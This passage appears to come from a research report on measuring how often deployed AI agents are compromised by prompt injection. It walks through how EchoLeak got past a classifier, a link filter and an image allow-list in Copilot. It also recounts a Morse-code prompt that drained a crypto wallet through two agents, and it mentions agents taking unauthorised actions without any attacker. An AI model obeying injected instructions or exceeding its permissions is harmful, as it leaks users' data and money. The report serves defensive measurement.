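| 0.9% | 0.13% | 0.26% |
| 1.2% | −0.25% | −0.52% |

The correction works well only when the alarm rate is far above the FPR. The estimate changes by a factor of about nine between an FPR of 0.1% and one of 0.9%, and few developers know their FPR that precisely. Horizon-Labs had no false alarms on AgentDojo's harmless outputs, but even that result is compatible with an FPR of up to 0.9%. A negative estimate means that chance has affected the counts or that the error rates don't apply to this traffic. Error rates often don't apply to new kinds of text, as Fomin found with company email.

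A trend is easier to estimate than a level, because a constant FPR largely cancels out when the developer subtracts one month's alarm rate from another's. But the FPR may not have been constant in Check Point's data, since its customers' prompts increasingly included large blocks of outside text. If the detection rate were 80% and attacks stayed at 0.1% of prompts, an increase in the FPR from 0.12% to 0.92% would raise the alarm rate from 0.2% to 1%.

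When attacks are very rare, it is better to have people review the alarms than to measure the FPR in advance. The phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues wrongly flagged about nine pages in a million, and measuring a rate that low would take hundreds of thousands of harmless pages. Reviewing the matches let them count the injections they had found without knowing the FPR. They couldn't tell how many the search had missed, so they describe their figures as a lower bound.

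### EchoLeak passed three defences in one chain

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and files. The security firm Aim Security found it in January 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question from the employee, it could follow the instructions to collect confidential data and leak it through its answer, without the employee clicking on anything.

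Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe three defences that the attack had to pass:

- A classifier checked incoming text for injections. The email was written like an ordinary request to its human recipient, and the classifier missed it.
- A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers. It didn't recognise one way of writing them.
- A content security policy limited the sites from which the user's program could load images. One of Microsoft's own services was on the approved list and could pass a request on to an outside server.

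Copilot also couldn't send email on its own, but the attack didn't need it to. Separate miss rates for the three defences would have been of little use, because the researchers built the attack chain by finding a way past each obstacle in turn. A person had no chance to intervene either, because the leak happened as soon as the answer appeared on the screen and would have looked like a broken image.

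Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and customers did not have to install anything. The details of the fix are less certain. Reddy and Gujral, who worked only from public information, say that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Both changes would remove routes for an attack without making the model better at ignoring an attacker's instructions.

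*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack chain in the same product, which researchers found in February 2024. It also began with an email and retrieved private data from the inbox, but the user had to click on a link. Microsoft fixed that chain in July 2024, yet the fix did not prevent EchoLeak, which followed six months later.

Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. These scores reflect how easily someone could exploit the vulnerability and how much damage that would do, so they can't be used to estimate how often attackers exploited it.

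### Confirmed losses in 2026

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes the clearest case of a real loss, in which an attacker sent a prompt in Morse code through the social network X and tricked two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring tokens worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet. This meets the definition of a compromise, though the attacker seems to have addressed the agents openly instead of hiding the instruction in material a user had asked them to read. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so the details deserve some caution.

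Rescana, a security company, also reports confirmed cryptocurrency payments after injections on websites, and attributes the finding to Zscaler and other firms. This account is second-hand, and the original transaction records would be needed to establish that hijacked agents made the payments for real users. Tests in which the same attacks succeeded against several models are evidence that the attacks can work, but they don't add to the number of victims.

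Criminal interest in attacking agents is probably growing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to target them. But tools for sale, malicious pages and successful demonstrations don't show how many agents have been compromised.

Some harmful actions by agents don't belong in the count because no injection caused them. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, agents produced unauthorised outcomes without any attacker. The harmful actions that Anthropic counted in real Claude Code sessions could also have come from an overeager agent. Check Point Research describes a hacker who put instructions in a configuration file so that a coding agent would help break into Mexican government agencies. The hacker was the agent's own user, so this wasn't an injection either. If a developer combined all of these into one total,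 a better injection detector might seem to achieve very little, because it can't prevent most of them.

### Incident counts without a denominator

A public database of compromises can't be used to calculate the rate per run, because nobody publishes the total number of runs across all the products it covers. If a database listed 10 compromises one year and 20 the next, but agents did four times as many runs in the second year, the rate per run would have halved.

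The list of incidents is also incomplete. In the ShadowLeak demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the theft might not appear in the user's browser or their company's monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. There is no evidence of a campaign against the public, but a company that checked only its own logs could have missed one.

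Publicity also distorts how often agents seem to be compromised, because a series of research demonstrations can look like a rise in real attacks even if no user lost anything. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes another demonstration, in which Check Point Research took email data from a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT. OpenAI closed that route.

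### What developers could measure in live systems

A developer could estimate the real rate of compromise much more accurately by logging, for every run, the outside content the agent read, the result from each layer of defence and the actions the system executed. Reviewers could then check the flagged runs and a random sample of the rest. The logs would also need to cover outgoing traffic from the developer's own servers.

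Outbound traffic is a promising signal of compromise. *Silent Egress* (2026) gave a small model 120 harmless web pages, and the agent never contacted the attacker's server, while most injected pages made it do so. This is encouraging but not surprising, because the harmless pages gave the agent no reason to contact that address. A real company wouldn't know the attacker's address in advance, and flagging unfamiliar addresses would have a much higher false-alarm rate because employees' agents contact new sites every day for good reasons.

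Decoys can measure how often attackers turn up. *OllamaDrama* (2026) put four imitation model servers on the internet for 84 days and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses, or about 870 per server per day. Most of the interactions were automated scanning, with some prompt injection, and the visitors contacted the servers directly. A developer could similarly set up mailboxes that no real person uses and count the malicious invitations that arrive, but these wouldn't attract attackers targeting a particular employee.

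Planted attacks can measure the ASR under real conditions, including the permissions users have chosen and the prompts they approve without reading. With users' consent, the developer could add a harmless injection to a small random share of runs, for example a calendar note containing an instruction to send a meaningless code to an address the developer owns. In a product with a million runs a day, adding the injection to one in 10,000 runs would give 3,000 trials in a month. If none succeeded and the trials were independent, the ASR for that kind of attack would be below about 0.1%. The developer would need to test many different techniques to estimate the ASR for attacks more broadly, and the test wouldn't measure how often real attackers try.

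The same planted attacks can show how many compromises the developer's investigators miss. If the investigators, who don't know which cases are planted, find 40% of the planted compromises and four real ones, there were probably about ten real ones in total. That estimate is too low if real attackers hide their attacks better than the testers do.
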